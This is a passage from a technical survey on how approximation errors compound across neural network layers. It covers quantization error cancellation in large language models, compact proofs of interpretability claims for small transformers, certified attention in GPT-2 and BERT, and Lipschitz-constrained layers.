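μₖ · ‖Wₖ‖_F · ‖hₖ₋₁‖ ≤ ‖Wₖhₖ₋₁‖

holds on every training input, where ‖Wₖ‖_F is the Frobenius norm. A large cushion means that the layer stretches real activations much more than it stretches random noise. In the example above, an activation in the strong direction gives a cushion of 0.71, and one perpendicular to it gives 0.07.

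The value 1/μₖ² equals the layer's noise sensitivity, which is the expected squared error in the output, divided by the output's squared length, when Gaussian noise is added to every input coordinate. The noise has a standard deviation equal to the length of the whole input. For an activation in the strong direction, the noise sensitivity is 1.99. With 100 coordinates, the added noise has 100 times the squared length of the activation, so the matrix reduces the relative squared error from 100 to 1.99.

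The interlayer cushion extends the idea to consecutive layers. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how those layers respond to a very small change in their input. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian's prediction is exact until the noise is large enough to switch a neuron on or off.

A layer's cushion is a worst case over the training inputs and an average over the noise, so a single training image with a poorly aligned activation is enough to make it small. Arora and colleagues compress the layers with a randomized algorithm to ensure that the noise is close to Gaussian, which ordinary rounding does not guarantee. They leave open whether cushions measured on training data hold over the whole domain.

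### Quantization error in large language models

Rounding the weights of a language model creates a small error in nearly every layer, and these errors can grow across dozens of layers. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) study them in detail in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* Their main test model is Qwen3-32B, which has 64 transformer blocks and about 32 billion weights. They rounded the weights in every block to NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which each group of 16 weights shares a scale, and left the final layer at full precision. They then ran the original and rounded models on the same passages of web text, encyclopedia articles and solved maths problems.

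Rounding changes each weight matrix by about 9.5%, measured by the Frobenius norm. Under the modelling assumption from Bernstein and colleagues described earlier, the relative error is (1 + r₁) ⋯ (1 + rₙ) − 1. Even if each of the 64 blocks contained only one matrix, this formula would predict an error 332 times as large as the output. But in the pretrained models that Chen and colleagues measured, the final error averages about 15% of the length of the hidden state, the vector that the residual connections carry from block to block. For Qwen3-32B, the average over the three kinds of text is 24.5%.

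Small weight errors alone can't explain why the final error is so small in pretrained models. Chen and colleagues also rounded the weights of untrained models, which are random. The relative error in each matrix was again about 9.5%, but the final error in untrained Qwen3-32B was 5.5 times as large as in the pretrained version, and the final error relative to the hidden state was 6.7 times as large. The other models show the same effect.

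| Model | Final relative error before training, as a multiple of the error after training |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.7 |
| OLMo3-32B | 5.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 3.7 |

Even in the untrained Qwen3-32B, the error grows roughly as the 0.8 power of depth, not exponentially. This amounts to a factor of 28 between the first block and the last, whereas a constant factor of 1.1 per block would amount to a factor of 405. The relative error grows still more slowly, roughly as the 0.3 power of depth, because the norm of the hidden state also grows. These are fits to 64 blocks, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that they hold for deeper networks.

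Error growth in random networks differs from both the exponential bounds and the growth in trained networks. It is slower than the bounds allow largely because of the direction of the errors. In the untrained model, the error that each block adds is almost exactly perpendicular to the error already in its input, so the squared lengths add. If every block added an error of the same length, the total would grow as the square root of depth. It grows faster at first because the added errors get larger, reaching half of their eventual squared length at about block 13. Chen and colleagues set out to explain the second gap, between random and trained networks.

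### New errors that oppose inherited ones

Let δₖ be the error vector after block k, which is the surrogate's hidden state minus the original's. A transformer block adds an update to the hidden state. If gₖ is the difference between the two models' updates, then δₖ = δₖ₋₁ + gₖ, and

‖δₖ‖² = ‖δₖ₋₁‖² + ‖gₖ‖² + 2 δₖ₋₁·gₖ.

This identity is exact and requires no assumptions about the network. The last term is positive if the update error points partly along the inherited error and negative if it points partly against it. For example, if the inherited error has length 3 and the update error has length 2, their sum has length 5 when they point the same way, about 3.6 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposite. The product bound relies on the triangle inequality, which gives an upper limit of 5 regardless of direction.

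In the pretrained Qwen3-32B, the last term is negative in most blocks. Over the first 48 blocks, it cancels 50.2% of the sum of the squared update errors. In the untrained model, its size never exceeds 0.16% of a block's squared update error.

Relative error also depends on how the hidden state grows. Write hₖ for the original hidden state, uₖ for the original update and Sₖ for the squared relative error ‖δₖ‖²/‖hₖ‖². Chen and colleagues prove that Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁ is the sum of three terms:

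(‖gₖ‖² − Sₖ₋₁‖uₖ‖²) / ‖hₖ‖²,
2 δₖ₋₁·gₖ / ‖hₖ‖²,
−2 Sₖ₋₁ hₖ₋₁·uₖ / ‖hₖ‖².

The first term is positive when the update has a larger relative error than the hidden state it is added to. The second term measures whether the update error opposes the inherited error. The third term is negative when the update points along the hidden state and so lengthens it. Over all 64 blocks of the pretrained model, the second term cancels 63.4% of the first, and the third cancels another 18.4%. In the untrained model, the second and third terms together total only 0.09% of the first.

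These percentages understate the effect of the opposition, because a smaller inherited error also leads to smaller errors in later blocks. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened in blocks 17 to 48, where the opposition is strongest. In one experiment, they removed the opposition by rotating each update error until it was perpendicular to the inherited error, keeping its length. This made the final relative error 2.94 times as large. In another, they reversed the sign of every update error that opposed the inherited error, which made the final relative error 8.41 times as large. After each intervention, they computed the next block's error from the modified hidden state, so the effects could accumulate across blocks.

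The perpendicular version better estimates how much the opposition matters, because reversing the errors creates a reinforcement that neither the trained nor the untrained model has. In the perpendicular version, the first of the three terms also became 4.3 times as large in total, which confirms that opposition keeps later errors small. Repeating the experiment on Qwen3-8B, in blocks 6 to 23, made the squared relative error 4.8 times as large. The interventions put the models in states they would not otherwise reach, but they provide much stronger evidence than a correlation between opposition and small errors.

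The opposition comes from how trained blocks respond to errors in their input. As in the proof of the product bound, each update error is the sum of the local error and the rounded block's response to the inherited error. The two parts have similar lengths, but the local error is nearly perpendicular to the inherited error in every block, and the response accounts for 99.9% of the cancellation. Splitting the update error in the other order, with the original block's response, gives nearly the same result.

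At least for rounding errors, trained blocks therefore behave partly like the update −0.5h in the earlier example, which shrinks errors. The product bound must treat them like the update 0.5h, which has the same Lipschitz constant but amplifies errors.

Training makes update errors oppose the inherited error. In successive checkpoints of OLMo3-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, this opposition starts near zero and grows stronger. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the randomness of training causes it. They also cite a 2025 study by Arjun Patrawala and colleagues, which found that later layers of language models partly cancel the updates of earlier ones even without rounding. But in Qwen3-32B, updates point along the hidden state in about two thirds of the blocks, while update errors point against the inherited error in more than four fifths. A general tendency of blocks to cancel earlier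 updates therefore does not fully explain the correction of errors.

The pattern barely changes with the rounding method. On Qwen3-4B, Chen and colleagues compared plain rounding with GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that use sample texts to reduce the damage from rounding. The block-by-block curves of opposition had correlations above 0.998. Rounding the activations instead of the weights gave a similar curve. Stronger opposition didn't always come with better predictions, because the methods also differ in how much new error they add.

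### Propagation gains and model size

Another way to describe the growth is to measure one amplification factor per block. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, use the approximation

Sₖ ≈ GₖSₖ₋₁ + Qₖ,

where Qₖ is the squared local error relative to the block's output. The propagation gain Gₖ compares the squared relative error before and after the original block, when the only error is the inherited one. Applying the formula to all n blocks gives

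Sₙ ≈ Σₖ Qₖ · Gₖ₊₁ ⋯ Gₙ.

This has the same form as the product bound's closed form, but uses squared errors instead of lengths and measured gains instead of Lipschitz constants. It estimates the error for the tested inputs and leaves out any overlap between the inherited and local errors.

Zhou and colleagues rounded five Qwen3 models to 3 bits with GPTQ and measured the gains. In the two smallest models, the gains stayed above 1 over many consecutive middle blocks. In the larger models, they were mostly near or slightly below 1, apart from isolated peaks. The larger models also had smaller local errors in most layers. In all five models, inherited error made up most of the total at every depth, so the gains affected the final error more than the local errors of the last blocks did.

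The table gives the share of accuracy above random guessing that each model kept after rounding, averaged over three types of task.

| Model | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.8% | 30.6% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.7% | 44.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.4% | 72.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 81.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.1% | 87.9% | 8.4% |

At 3 bits, larger models are more accurate, as the gains would suggest. At 2 bits, every model fails, so larger models lose their advantage once the local errors are large enough.

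The approximation explains 98% of the variance in the logarithm of the squared relative error on a set of everyday reasoning questions, and 92% on maths problems. The gains and local errors come from the same runs as the totals, so this fit doesn't test predictions on new data, but it does show that the omitted terms are usually small. Chen and colleagues found that local errors are nearly perpendicular to inherited ones, which suggests why these terms are small.

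The two studies are compatible, but they account for cancellation differently. Chen and colleagues find that it removes much of the error, while the formula of Zhou and colleagues has no separate term for it because the gain already includes it. Chen and colleagues count a block's response to inherited error as part of the new error. Zhou and colleagues count it as part of the propagation, so a response that opposes the inherited error makes the gain smaller.

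A block can also have a gain above 1 when its response partly opposes the inherited error. Suppose the error and the response both have length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.25. The squared length after the block is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the error grows, but less than it would without the opposition. The small Qwen3 models may therefore correct errors too weakly, or not at all. Chen and colleagues did not test those two sizes, and they used 4-bit rounding, so the studies don't show whether model size or coarser rounding causes the amplification.

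### Which errors matter

As the rounded matrix W showed in the first section, the size of a local error depends on which activations reach the layer. Zhou and colleagues separate this effect from the size of the weight change. For one output neuron with weights w and weight error Δw, they write the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels as

M + S − N.

M compares the squared length of w with that of Δw, S measures how strongly the activations point along w, and N measures how strongly they point along Δw. A bound of the form ‖ΔW‖ · ‖h‖ assumes the worst possible value of N.

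Lowering the precision mainly reduces M. Changing the rounding method changes both M and N. Plain rounding has a low M and a high N, while SpQR, the most accurate of the four methods tested, has a higher M and a lower N. Changing the text leaves M fixed. Maths problems had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio of three kinds of text, mainly because their activations align more strongly with the weight errors.

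Some methods use the local error to correct the inherited one. Chen and colleagues describe Quantization Error Propagation, a 2025 method by Yamato Arai and Yuma Ichikawa. It accounts for the error from earlier layers when fitting each new layer, adjusting the target output to compensate. Plain rounding leaves room for this correction because the local error it produces is nearly perpendicular to the inherited error. The approach is consistent with the finding that inherited error dominates. But it relies on sample texts, and an adjustment that cancels errors on those texts may add to errors on others.

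The total length of an error is also a poor predictor of its effect on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of models of different sizes and checked whether the one with the higher signal-to-noise ratio also kept more of its accuracy. It did in 47.7% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance, when they computed the ratio from the total energy of all activations, and in nearly 90% when they used the median over individual coordinates. A few coordinates with very large values can dominate the total, as they can dominate a Euclidean error bound.

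### From the last hidden state to the next word

The final layer of a language model scores each word or word fragment in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the hidden state with a vector stored for that entry. In Qwen3-32B, rounding rotates the hidden state entering this layer by about 12.5 degrees on average, but changes the angle between the hidden state and a stored vector by only 0.16 degrees on average.

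High dimension explains most of this difference. If the rotation has a random direction in a space of d dimensions, the average change in the angle to a fixed vector is smaller than the rotation by a factor of about √(π(d − 1)/2). For this model the factor is about 90, close to the measured value. In the worst case, the hidden state rotates straight towards one stored vector, and the angle between them changes by the full 12.5 degrees.

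The relative change in a score is roughly proportional to the tangent of the angle between the hidden state and the stored vector. The most likely words tend to have the smallest angles, so their scores change least. This helps explain why average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. Nearly all of that drop came from WinoGrande, where accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.5%.

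Individual predictions change much more often than you would expect from these averages. The rounded model's most likely next word differed from the original's at 8.3% of positions in the maths problems, 10.7% in web text and 12.7% in encyclopedia articles. Many of these changes do not affect a benchmark score, but they would matter to anyone who needs the surrogate to reproduce the original's behaviour exactly.

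Chen and colleagues always gave both models the same text. When a model generates its own text, a different word changes the input for everything that follows. If the two models' most likely words differed independently at 10.7% of positions, and each model always chose its most likely word, they would generate the same 20 words only about 10% of the time. The true rate may be higher, because models often give their most likely word a higher probability in text they generate themselves.

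### Replacement layers built for interpretation

To study a language model, researchers sometimes replace the feed-forward parts of its blocks with transcoders. A transcoder is a wide layer trained to reproduce a feed-forward part's output with only a few neurons active at a time, which makes it easier to interpret. When transcoders replace these parts at many depths, their errors can accumulate, as rounding errors do.

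Errors may not grow as slowly when transcoders replace the feed-forward parts as they do in quantized models. A quantized block keeps almost the same weights as the original, so it responds to an inherited error in almost the same way, and this response produces the cancellation. A transcoder is trained on the original model's activations, and nothing in that training ensures that it will counteract an error in its input, even if its local error is small. The replacement could therefore weaken the correction as well as add new errors.

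Zhou and colleagues' method works whenever the activations of the original and compressed models can be compared, so it could test this directly. For a surrogate with transcoders, the important comparison is how the original block and its replacement each respond to error inherited from earlier layers. Testing one transcoder at a time would miss the problem because its block would then receive no inherited error.

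### Rare failures and untested inputs

A few positions in a text can behave very differently from the rest. Chen and colleagues excluded positions where the two models' hidden states differed in length by more than 50% at any depth, which removed 0.28% of positions across their models and datasets. They report these failures separately, and only some of them changed the predicted word probabilities badly.

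Excluding a few extreme positions strongly affects the estimate of cancellation. Averaged over models and datasets, opposition cancelled 57.7% of the newly added relative error when the most extreme 0.08% of positions were removed, but 30.4% when every position was included. Including them hardly changed the average final error, which rose from 0.147 to 0.148.

Error growth also depends on the kind of text, so measurements on one kind may not hold for another. In Qwen3-32B, errors grew faster on maths problems than on web text after about block 36, because the maths problems produced larger updates relative to the hidden state. When Chen and colleagues rescaled these updates to match those on web text, the final squared relative error fell by 48.8%.

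Each dataset in the main tests had 64 passages of 512 positions, or 32,768 positions in all. A failure that occurs at one position in a million would probably not appear in a sample of that size. More text would reveal rarer failures, but no sample of ordinary text puts an upper limit on the error for an input chosen to cause a failure.

A proof that used cancellation would need a limit that holds for every input and every possible error. Suppose a block's update φ satisfies two conditions for all hidden states h and errors δ in the domain:

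‖φ(h + δ) − φ(h)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖,
δ·(φ(h + δ) − φ(h)) ≤ −c‖δ‖².

The first condition is that the update has Lipschitz constant K, and the second is that its response always opposes the error by at least a fixed amount c. By the identity for squared lengths, the block then multiplies errors by at most √(1 − 2c + K²). With K = 0.5 and c = 0.2, this factor is 0.92, while the Lipschitz constant alone gives 1.5. Over 64 blocks, a factor of 0.92 would make an inherited error about 180 times smaller, while a factor of 1.5 would allow it to grow about 10¹¹ times larger.

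Chen and colleagues measured the average direction of a block's response to one set of errors, so their result is much weaker than the second condition. A block could oppose all the errors that rounding produces on ordinary text and still amplify an error in another direction. In nearly a fifth of the blocks of Qwen3-32B, even the average response did not oppose the inherited error.

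## Attempts to prove interpretations of whole models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights to work out which algorithm the network uses. The resulting explanation acts as a surrogate for the network that keeps the parts of each weight matrix the algorithm needs and treats the rest as noise. Researchers usually test such explanations on sample inputs, but a few have tried to prove that a model behaves as explained on every input. Such a proof requires a limit on how much the discarded noise can grow as it passes from one component to the next.

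### A transformer that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention layer with a single head and no feed-forward part, and represents each number as a vector of 32 coordinates. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

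Each model's head gives every number a score that depends almost entirely on the number's size and rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1. The softmax function exponentiates the scores to get attention weights, so each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their attention. On the input (10, 9, 9, 9), the 10 receives about 53% of the attention, and on (10, 5, 5, 5) it receives more than 99%.

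Gross and colleagues wanted to prove statements of the form "this model's accuracy over all inputs is at least b". Each proof consists of a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the true accuracy, whatever the weights are, and a record of running that calculation on one model's weights. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Although accuracy is an average, an input counts as correct only if the answer stays correct when the unexplained parts take their most harmful possible values, so errors compound as they do in a worst-case bound.

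They compared 102 proof strategies. The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. The cubic proof checks only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other number. This is enough because attention computes a weighted average, which can't be worse than the worst thing it averages. The number of such cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64 here.

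The other 100 strategies are sub-cubic, so they can't examine every combination of three numbers. They bound parts of the calculation separately and add up the worst cases. For example, the last number also affects the output through a direct path that bypasses attention. A sub-cubic proof can find the most harmful effect any number has through this path and assume it occurs in every sequence.

The table gives average results over the 151 models.

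| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank scores and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, scores bounded factor by factor | 2 million | 31.6% |
| Sub-cubic, scores and direct path bounded factor by factor | 2 million | 28.3% |

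The last four proofs require no fewer operations than the simplest sub-cubic proof for a model of this size. They matter because their number of operations grows more slowly as the model's vocabulary and width increase, so they indicate what might happen with a larger model.

A sub-cubic proof may bound two quantities separately even though both depend on the largest number. This is the dependence problem described earlier for intervals, and it causes some of the lost accuracy. Gross and colleagues reduce the loss by moving the part that varies most with that number from one quantity to the other before bounding them. Without this step, the certified accuracy of the simplest sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

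More accurate interpretations also gave better bounds. Several proofs replace the matrix of attention scores with a rank-one matrix that captures only the sizes of the numbers. When a model's score matrix was closer to rank one, proofs of this kind certified a higher accuracy at the same proof length. The relationship was loose, accounting for 41% of the variance in the clearest case.

### Noise in a chain of four matrices

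Approximation errors compound within the attention scores. The score matrix has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the model can attend to. It is the product of four smaller matrices: one that turns the last number into a vector, two from the attention head, and one that turns the attended number into a vector. The product's largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the next largest about 13, so a rank-one approximation loses very little.

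Checking this description exactly requires multiplying the four matrices together. That is easy for 64 numbers, but for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 768 it takes about 2 trillion multiplications, even though each of the two large matrices has only about 38 million entries. A proof whose length is proportional to the number of parameters is too short to include the product.

Gross and colleagues therefore approximate each matrix before multiplying. They split off the two strongest directions of each outer matrix and the strongest direction of each inner one. Expanding the product gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. In 35 of them, at least one factor has rank one, so computing them exactly takes few operations. The last term is the product of the four leftover matrices, which look like random noise.

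The proof requires a bound on how much this last term can change the difference between two scores in the same row. Only differences matter, because adding the same amount to every score in the row leaves the attention weights unchanged. For their main model, Gross and colleagues tried several ways to bound this change.

| Method | Bound on the change |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation from the full product | 1.85 |
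| Spectral norm of the full product | 10.7 |
| Product of the four spectral norms | 43 |
| Frobenius norm of the full product | 17 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 |
| Row differences, after multiplying the four matrices into two | 7.94 |
| Row differences, one factor at a time | 97 |

The slides for a conference talk on the work, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), give 1.8 for the exact value and 97 for the factor-by-factor bound, which agrees with the paper's appendix. They also give 5.7 for the method that first multiplies the four matrices into two, but in the appendix that figure (5.67) comes from splitting off two directions from all four matrices instead of only the outer ones.

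The row-difference method rests on a simple inequality. For two matrices A and B, the difference between any two entries in row r of AB is at most

Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · (the largest difference between two entries in row k of B).

Applying the inequality to one factor at a time multiplies the absolute values of the matrices, as interval propagation does, so positive and negative terms can't cancel. Accounting for the cancellation would require working out how the signs combine, which is the calculation the proof is meant to avoid.

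The loss is about as large as expected for random matrices. The earlier estimate of a factor of √(2n/π) per multiplication, for layers of width n, gives a factor of 4.5 at width 32 and about 92 over three multiplications. The bound of 97 is 52 times the exact value, so lost cancellation is enough to explain the whole gap.

A bound of 97 severely weakens the proof. The model divides the scores by √32 before the softmax, so a rise of 1.24 per number after the division corresponds to about 7 before it. Noise of 97 could therefore outweigh a gap of about 14 between two numbers, while noise of 1.85 outweighs only a quarter of the gap between neighbouring numbers. Under the larger bound, the proof can guarantee that the head favours the largest number only when every smaller number in the sequence is at least 14 below it, which holds for about 40% of inputs. For the main model, certified accuracy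 falls from 64% with the 5.67 bound to 29% with the factor-by-factor bound.

The paper's main text describes the bound that results from this compounding as trivial. That seems too harsh for the factor-by-factor version, since guessing would be right only 1.6% of the time. "Trivial" does fit the product of the four Frobenius norms, because a change of 2,732 would outweigh a gap of 390, and the numbers only go up to 63.

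This growth all happens within one attention layer, so a network doesn't have to be deep for errors to compound. Because there is no activation function between the four matrices, multiplying them together removes the slack, and modern hardware can do that even for fairly large models. Deep networks have no equally simple fix because there are nonlinear operations between their layers.

### Whether a short explanation exists

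Gross and colleagues tested whether the leftover product is small because of something the model learned. They replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random numbers from the same distributions and repeated this 100 times. The largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The product is therefore also small for random noise of the same size, without any learned mechanism.

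They conjecture that there is often no short, human-understandable description of why noise fails to compound across the layers of a network. They point to work by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues on error correction in randomly initialised networks. If the conjecture is right, better interpretation alone will not solve the problem. Almost all random matrices with entries of this size have a small product, but a proof has to rule out that these four matrices are an exception. A short summary, such as a list of norms, can't do that if some exceptional matrices have the same summary.

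The evidence for the conjecture is limited to one product of matrices in very small models, and nobody has proved that a short explanation is impossible. The leftover matrices are also not entirely random, since the exact value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations above the random average. The errors are larger for larger numbers, and Gross and colleagues suggest that training tolerates more noise there because a larger maximum tends to exceed the next-largest number by more. The partial cancellation of inherited errors in large language models, described in the previous section, is another regularity that a proof might be able to use.

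### Alternatives to a full proof

The slides name three possible responses to compounding errors: heuristic arguments, sampling and fine-tuning. Each gives up a different part of the original claim.

A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent unless someone has identified a connection between them. Gross and colleagues suggest moving from worst-case limits to such typical-case guarantees, citing *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. In Gross and colleagues' own test with random matrices, assuming that the leftover entries are independent gives an estimate of about 1.31 for the largest difference. This is far closer to the exact value than 97 is, but it is too low. A heuristic estimate can therefore be wrong in the unsafe direction, and the calculation doesn't reveal connections that nobody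 has noticed.

Sampling gives a statistical guarantee. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, its accuracy is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence. This bound is much higher than any sub-cubic proof reached, and it takes far less work than brute force. But a model with 99.9% accuracy would still get almost 17,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong. Sampling also doesn't test the interpretation, because it checks only the model's answers and requires no understanding of how the model works.

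Fine-tuning means training the model further, for example until the leftover noise is small enough for a loose bound to suffice. This could allow an ordinary proof that covers every input, but as with training for interval bounds, the proof would apply to the retrained model, not the original.

### Bounding a feed-forward layer without running it

The models that find the largest number have no feed-forward layer. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a feed-forward layer in transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. These one-layer models have a width of 128, fixed attention weights, and 512 ReLU neurons in the feed-forward layer. There are 3,481 possible input pairs.

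Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate integrals. In the main model, they fall into four groups, each of which works with waves of one frequency k. Neuron i in a group has its own phase φᵢ, and for inputs a and b the group adds approximately

Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

to the score of each possible answer c, apart from a factor that depends on a − b. If the phases are spread evenly around a circle and there are many neurons, the sum approaches an integral that equals ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)). This is largest when c is the correct answer.

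The approximation works like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies a rectangle whose width comes from its weights and whose height is the value of the curve at φᵢ. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so at a distance z from φᵢ, the rectangle's height is off by at most 2z. Adding up this limit over all the rectangles bounds the error for every a, b and c at once. The calculation needs only one pass through the neurons, so it is much shorter than testing every input.

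For 128 evenly spaced neurons, the limit would be about 18% of the integral's average size. The trained neurons are less regular, and each output phase is only approximately twice the input phase. The table compares the resulting bounds with the errors that Yip and colleagues measured by trying every input, both as a share of the integral's average size.

| Frequency | Measured error | Proved bound |
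|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

These bounds are non-vacuous because they are below 100%, the error from replacing the integral with zero. But they are 11 to 16 times larger than the measured errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to cancellation. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, so excesses partly cancel neighboring shortages. The researchers know of no efficient way to account for this, so the bound adds the errors as if they all had the same sign.

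They repeated the analysis on 150 other models. In 100 of the 151 models, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. These 100 models contained 358 groups of neurons, and in 82% of the groups all the measured errors were below 0.1, on a scale where the integral's average size is 0.85. For those groups, the median upper bound on the integration error was 0.40, or 47% of the integral's average size.

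The result covers only part of the feed-forward layer. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the bound applies only to the |x|/2 part of each group's main frequency. It leaves out the x/2 part, weaker frequencies, biases and the connections that bypass the layer. These omissions matter because the formula derived from the integral explains only 86% of the variance in the model's scores. To cover everything, Yip and colleagues propose splitting each matrix into an idealised part and a noise term, then bounding the effects of all the noise terms. That would bring back the compounding problem, and they haven't yet certified a whole model's accuracy in this way.

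### Certified attention in pretrained transformers

A proof can cover a small region around one input to a larger model, instead of all inputs to a tiny one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for BERT-tiny, which classifies the sentiment of sentences, and for two versions of the language model GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. (They are not the group that developed QEBVerif.) They let every coordinate of every token's vector vary by up to ε and check whether an attention head still gives the most attention to the same token. They also certify limits on how much attention chosen tokens receive and on how evenly attention is spread.

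In most tests, ε is between 0.0005 and 0.002. A value of 0.001 to 0.002 covers 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest vector of a different token. The region therefore contains no other text, and the certificate does not cover even a single-word change. Zhang and colleagues also tried much larger regions that contain five paraphrases of a sentence and all mixtures of them. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, they could certify the most attended token in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for the other.

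Certification can reveal differences between heads that an ordinary interpretation gives the same role. Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 0.10, that attend to an earlier copy of a repeated word. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences in which a name occurs twice. At ε = 0.0005, they could certify head 0.10 on all 60 sentences and head 0.1 on only one. At ε = 0.002, they couldn't certify either head on any sentence. Even without perturbations, head 0.1 showed the expected pattern on only 36 sentences, so part of the difference was visible without certification.

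Later layers are harder to certify. Zhang and colleagues describe the possible activations with polynomial versions of the zonotopes discussed earlier. When they passed these sets through the network one layer at a time, they could certify nothing in the third and fourth layers of a small four-layer transformer, and nothing in the second layer of GPT-2 small. The number of variables in the description grows with every layer, and simplifying the description discards the dependence between activations that kept it accurate.

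They therefore replaced the layer-by-layer calculation with one linear approximation of all the earlier layers together. If f is the function that these layers compute and x₀ is the original input, then

f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + Jδ + R,

where J is the Jacobian of the whole stack at x₀ and R is the remainder. The Jacobian combines the slopes of the layers with their signs, so errors that cancel between layers also cancel in Jδ. In the same way, multiplying the four matrices together removed the slack in the attention scores. Only the remainder needs a pessimistic bound, and it is small if the region is small.

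In the table below, the certified share is the share of cases in which the method ruled out a change in the most attended token. The next column gives the share in which a search found no change, so the true share can't be higher than that.

| Model and layer | ε | Certified | No change found | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% |
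| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% |

The gap in the second layer of GPT-2 arises mainly because the method keeps only some of the Jacobian's columns (128 of 6,144 in the smaller model) and adds the absolute values of the others to the remainder. The 6,144 columns correspond to inputs of just eight tokens. For GPT-2 medium, each case took about 45 minutes.

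Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to final outputs, at ε = 0.002. For BERT-tiny, they certified the predicted sentiment in 95% of cases. For GPT-2 small, they certified in 45 of 50 cases that the most likely next token would stay ahead of the others in the top 20. When they compared it with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they certified 20 of 50 cases. They attribute the drop to a conservative Lipschitz bound on the tokens outside the top 20.

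But these certificates aren't full proofs beyond the first layer. Bounding the remainder requires knowing how much the slopes of f can change anywhere in the region, which is too hard to compute exactly. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the change at 30 sampled points, take the largest value and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 for BERT-tiny and 2 for complete runs of GPT-2. The value at a point they didn't sample could still be larger.

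They nevertheless describe all their certificates as sound, because a proved limit on the remainder also exists and is larger than the sampled one. That argument fails because a number below a proved upper limit can still be below the true value. Their searches for counterexamples are better evidence. The searches found none in 450 combinations of input and ε, which suggests that the sampled remainder is usually large enough but doesn't rule out exceptions.

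Using the proved limit on the remainder instead would close the logical gap, but a fully proved certificate for the later layers would then again depend on multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. In tests on the four-layer transformer, the proved remainder was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one, even with the sampled one's safety margin included.

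## Networks trained to keep their Lipschitz bound small

Developers can train a network to have a small product bound instead of looking for a tighter bound after training. Interval training does this with boxes, while the methods in this section limit the Lipschitz constant of each layer.

### Layers with a constant of at most 1

If no layer's constant exceeds 1, no later layer can enlarge an error, and the closed form for the end-to-end error becomes a plain sum:

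eₙ ≤ d₁ + d₂ + ⋯ + dₙ.

If no layer enlarges errors, 128 layers with local errors of at most 0.01 give an output error of at most 1.28. If each layer could enlarge errors by 10%, the bound would be about 20,000. Rounding can push a replacement layer's Lipschitz constant slightly above 1, so the simplest approach is to use the original network's constants and measure the local errors on the surrogate's activations.

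A small Lipschitz constant means little unless the outputs stay large enough to be useful. In a 12-layer ReLU network without biases, where each layer has norm 2, halving every weight reduces each norm to 1 but also makes the outputs 4,096 times smaller. An error of a given size is then 4,096 times larger relative to the outputs.

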